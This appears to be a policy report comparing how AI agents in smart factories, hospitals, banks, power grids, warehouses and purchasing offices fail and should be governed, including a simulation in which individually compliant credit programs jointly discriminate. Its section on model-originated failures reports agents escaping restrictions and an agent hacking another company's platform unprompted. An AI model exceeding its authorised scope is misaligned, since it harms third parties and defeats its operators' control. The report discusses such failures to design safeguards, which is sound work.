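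Safety institutions are the best documented part of the comparison. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets up certification schemes that include what Reed and colleagues call, in effect, a driving test for vehicles. *Beyond Component Testing*, a 2026 survey of how to validate AI agents, describes US medical device guidance that explicitly calls for control of later changes. US banks have supervisory guidance on model risk. Office agents have the least specialised oversight, but they often work where mistakes are easy to find. Reid and colleagues note that agents do well at software engineering because programs can check the output and errors surface quickly.

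Rare failures, like safety institutions, are not unique to factories. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so by the rule of three, a maker of self-driving cars would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars do no worse. Trading firms can also lose control faster than a person can respond. In August 2012, faulty software cost the American firm Knight Capital about $460 million in roughly 45 minutes.

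*Beyond Component Testing* (2026) compares medical care, industrial operations and road transport by describing a failure in each, step by step. A medical agent uses laboratory results that are 105 minutes old, although the limit is 60. An industrial agent uses machine settings saved before a software update. A highway agent relies on an outdated map layer as fog sets in. All three agents act on stale data even though each of their components passes its tests.

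These failures are constructed examples that the survey deliberately matches, so they can't show how often stale data cause harm in each setting. The survey cites better evidence, a review of 49 healthcare agents that found almost none could monitor drift after deployment. Hospitals therefore have the same gap that Ren and colleagues found in industry.

### Joint harm in finance

Agents that behave acceptably on their own can also do harm together in a bank. de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, simulated 200 programs that approve or reject credit applications. There were two groups of applicants, equally creditworthy on average, but one group had thin files, meaning few past credit records. Each program scored an applicant as

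score = estimated creditworthiness − (caution × uncertainty)

The uncertainty was 0.65 for people with thin files and 0.30 for the others. At a caution of 0.3, the programs deducted 0.195 from the first group and 0.09 from the second. If caution rose to 1, the deductions would be 0.65 and 0.30, and the difference would grow from 0.105 to 0.35.

In the simulation, the programs became more cautious in response to a shared signal about losses. The difference in approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, eight times the researchers' limit. Yet every program passed its own check on every decision, because the check required only that applicants with the same score get the same answer.

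The example plant's late shafts followed the same pattern, but even a single credit program with this scoring rule would disadvantage people with little credit history, so much of the problem lies in a check that ignored approval rates. The simulation used simple formulas rather than language models, had no data from a real bank, and concerned lending, not trading.

The paper also tested a remedy in which a separate controller monitored approval rates across all the programs and restricted the most cautious ones. With this controller, the difference stayed at about 5 points. The controller could measure the difference exactly and without delay, which a real bank couldn't do. The shared cap on delays suggested for the example plant uses the same idea.

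### Power grids and chemical plants

The power grid is the clearest counterexample to the claim that only smart factories combine these features. Its transformers, turbines and switches were made by many manufacturers over several decades. Everything connected to it shares one frequency, so an agent that changes the output of one generator affects the readings at all the others. Large blackouts have physical consequences and are too rare to provide much training data.

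Power grids also have problems with alarms, as factories do. Before the blackout of August 2003, which affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room without the operators knowing.

Chemical plants are an even closer match to factories, and engineers already treat the two as similar. The benchmarks for alarm load come from process plants, and IEC 61508 applies across industries.

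A defender of the argument could count chemical plants as factories, as is done in American labour statistics. But the category would then include both chemical plants and cake makers, and it would be much harder to say what all its members have in common. If the category excludes chemical plants, at least two other settings share nearly every feature of the smart factory.

### Differences among factories

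The same maintenance agent would face different problems in a chip plant, a bakery and a car factory. The chip plant has sensors on almost everything and puts each wafer through hundreds of steps, so a small error can affect weeks of work. The bakery has fewer sensors, and its main risks include contamination and dough that spoils within hours. On the car factory's production line, hundreds of robots work in sequence, and one stopped robot can hold up all the others.

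Injury rates give a rough measure of how much factories vary. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *number and rate of nonfatal work injuries by industry subsector* lists these American rates for one year:

| Industry | Injuries per 100 full-time workers |
|---|---|
| Computers and electronics | 0.8 |
| Chemicals | 1.7 |
| Transport equipment | 3.1 |
| Food | 3.5 |
| Wood products | 4.9 |
| All manufacturing | 2.8 |
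| Utilities | 1.5 |
| Hospitals | 4.6 |

The injury rates for utilities and hospitals both fall within the range for factories. Rates also differ within food manufacturing. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Incidence rate and number of nonfatal occupational injuries by industry, California, 2024*, the rate was 2.1 in poultry processing, 3.3 in bakeries and 8.6 in slaughtering animals other than poultry.

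These figures include strains, cuts and falls, most of which have nothing to do with AI. They leave out patients harmed by hospitals and customers injured by faulty products. They can't be used to rank settings by how dangerous their agents are, but they show that whether a workplace is a factory is a poor guide to how dangerous it is.

### Failures that come from the model

Some failures begin in the language model and can occur wherever a company installs it, whether the agent built on it orders steel or answers customers. Reed and colleagues warn that an agent may confuse correlation with causation, put its user's aims ahead of other people's interests, or escape restrictions that keep it from reaching its goal. They cite a newspaper report from July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked another company's platform by itself.

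Industries would therefore waste effort by each testing whether a model stays within its authorised scope, since the model's developer or an independent laboratory can do much of that testing once. But a general test can't show what the agent could reach in a particular building. A model that exceeds its authority in an office may delete files, while in the example plant it may raise a trolley's speed beyond what the scanner was set for. The cause is the same, but the plant needs a speed limit in the trolley's safety controller, which testing the model can't provide.

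### What a factory can control

Factories differ from many other settings more in what their managers can do about hazards than in the hazards themselves. Managers can fence off a robot, decide who may enter and train everyone who works near the machines, while a car has to cope with any child who runs into the road. Managers can also keep the lighting constant, mark routes on the floor and limit a fan to a narrow range of speeds, so that the agent works under conditions close to those in its tests.

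A plant can also usually stop production at the cost of some money. A hospital can't pause a patient's illness, and a grid operator who cuts off customers to protect the network harms those customers.

The ability to stop machines partly answers a general objection to safeguards for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that an emergency kill switch works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it, which is hard for an agent in a novel situation. A light curtain avoids this difficulty because engineers only have to specify one trigger, a person crossing the beam, whatever the agent is doing. The paper also warns that nobody can roll back an irreversible action, and this applies fully to soft gears that have already left the plant.

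These advantages are real, but they don't hold in every case. Stopping a load of red-hot steel halfway into an oil tank is dangerous, and the example plant's night supervisor had no training in heat treatment. Fences and training also haven't made factories unusually safe. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026) gives a 2025 rate of 2.5 cases per 100 full-time workers in manufacturing, compared with 2.3 in all private industry. The manufacturing rate would presumably be higher without those measures.

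Other places share the smart factory's advantages. A container port can restrict access and train its workers, and an underground mine can control who enters a tunnel. A rule that relaxes some requirements where untrained people can't enter would suit all three without mentioning factories.

### An automated warehouse

Suppose the gear maker rents a warehouse and fills it with 300 identical driverless trolleys. Software assigns them jobs and routes, and they can hit people, so the warehouse has interacting agents and physical action. But its equipment varies much less than the plant's, and moving a box doesn't change its contents the way a furnace changes steel.

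Some failures would also be more common. If a trolley loses its position once in 3,000 hours of operation, the warehouse's 300 trolleys, running day and night, would have 2.4 such failures a day. The plant's five would have one every 25 days. The warehouse could collect enough examples to test its agent properly in a few months, whereas the plant would need years. But a bad update could stop all 300 trolleys at once.

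US statistics group warehousing with transport rather than manufacturing. If AI rules followed that division, an AI-controlled trolley would come under different rules when it moved from the plant's own storeroom to a rented warehouse, although it could injure a worker in the same way in both places. The warehouse might get the weaker rules, even though warehousing has the higher injury rate, at 4.4 per 100 full-time workers in 2025.

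The EU avoids this problem because its Machinery Regulation applies to the trolley as a product, wherever it runs. Rules attached to machines can therefore cover the hazard better than rules attached to buildings. But they miss effects that depend on how a company uses the machine, such as how many trolleys one person supervises.

### A purchasing agent in the factory office

An agent that buys steel for a factory has little in common with the agents on the factory floor. It doesn't move machinery, its mistakes are financial, and a person can often cancel an order before the supplier acts on it.

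The National Law Review describes a hypothetical car-parts maker whose agent reduces its steel orders because of a faulty demand forecast. The company then faces a dispute over minimum volumes, pays extra for urgent freight and may owe its customer a penalty. A light curtain or a vibration limit would not prevent this, but a limit on how far the agent may change an order would, and that limit would work equally well for a supermarket chain.

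The purchasing agent also deals with suppliers, which may respond through their own agents. It belongs to a federated or open setting under Reid and colleagues' division, because the plant controls only one side of the exchange. In that respect, it is more like a bank's agent that negotiates with other banks than like the furnace agents, which all belong to the plant.

The National Law Review suggests three levels of control based on autonomy and the severity of possible consequences, but in practice it defines them by autonomy alone. AI that gives advice gets the lightest checks, AI whose proposals need approval gets more, and AI that acts by itself gets the most. The severity of a mistake has to count separately, because otherwise an agent that reorders office paper unaided would need continuous monitoring and an emergency shutdown, while one that recommends hardening temperatures would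 need only standard validation and periodic review.

An office agent can also have physical effects without controlling a machine. Suppose the purchasing agent buys cheaper steel that meets the order's specification but hardens less deeply. The furnace runs its usual program, and the gears come out with soft cores. The plant should require the process engineer's approval for a new source or grade of steel, but let the agent reorder familiar steel within a spending limit.

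### Sector or features

Governments use both general and sector-specific rules for AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counted 101 laws, guidelines and similar instruments, 25 of which govern a single sector. Ten of the jurisdictions issued all 25, and the other ten used only general instruments. The count does not measure whether general or sector-specific rules protect people better.

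*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, suggests that cross-sector rules could be preferable where agents undermine a very wide range of existing laws, and that sector-specific rules could be more appropriate where agents disrupt particular economic activities. This division makes sense for lawmakers, but a plant manager still has to know which precautions a particular agent needs.

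*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposes describing agents by their autonomy, efficacy (how far they can affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. On this view, agents with very restricted autonomy may need only simple measures such as periodic review. But the example plant's energy agent can drive a furnace to its temperature limit even though its permissions are narrow. Governance therefore has to consider the features of an agent's setting as well as those of the agent.

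A test based on features gives sensible answers for the cases above:

| Question | Energy agent | Warehouse trolleys | Purchasing agent | Precaution if yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the same reading require different actions on different machines? | Yes | Seldom | No | Approve the agent by class of asset |
| Can other agents change the result of its actions? | Yes | Yes | Yes, including other companies' agents | Test them together and limit combined effects |
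| Are serious failures too rare to test from records? | Yes | For some failures | For some failures | Start with narrow limits and widen them slowly |
| Could someone be hurt before a person can respond? | Yes | Yes | No | Use a separate safety system |
| Could a mistake become irreversible before anyone checks it? | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, once the supplier cuts the steel | Require a check before that point |

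The precautions for a setting should therefore depend on its features. Power grids and chemical plants have the same combination of features as smart factories, so that combination doesn't justify a separate set of principles for factories. Even if it were unique to factories, rules written for each feature could cover them, as long as someone also tested how the features interact.

An advantage of sector rules is that a company can easily tell whether they apply. It is much harder to dispute whether a company owns a furnace than whether two of its agents interact. Regulators could reduce disputes of the second kind by presuming that certain equipment has certain features unless the company shows otherwise. For example, they could presume that any two agents with access to the same furnace interact.

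Sector bodies are also better placed to set numerical limits for the precautions and to inspect the results. The same principle may require a furnace agent and a hospital agent to stop when conditions fall outside their tested range, but setting that range requires a heat-treatment engineer for the furnace and a doctor for the hospital.
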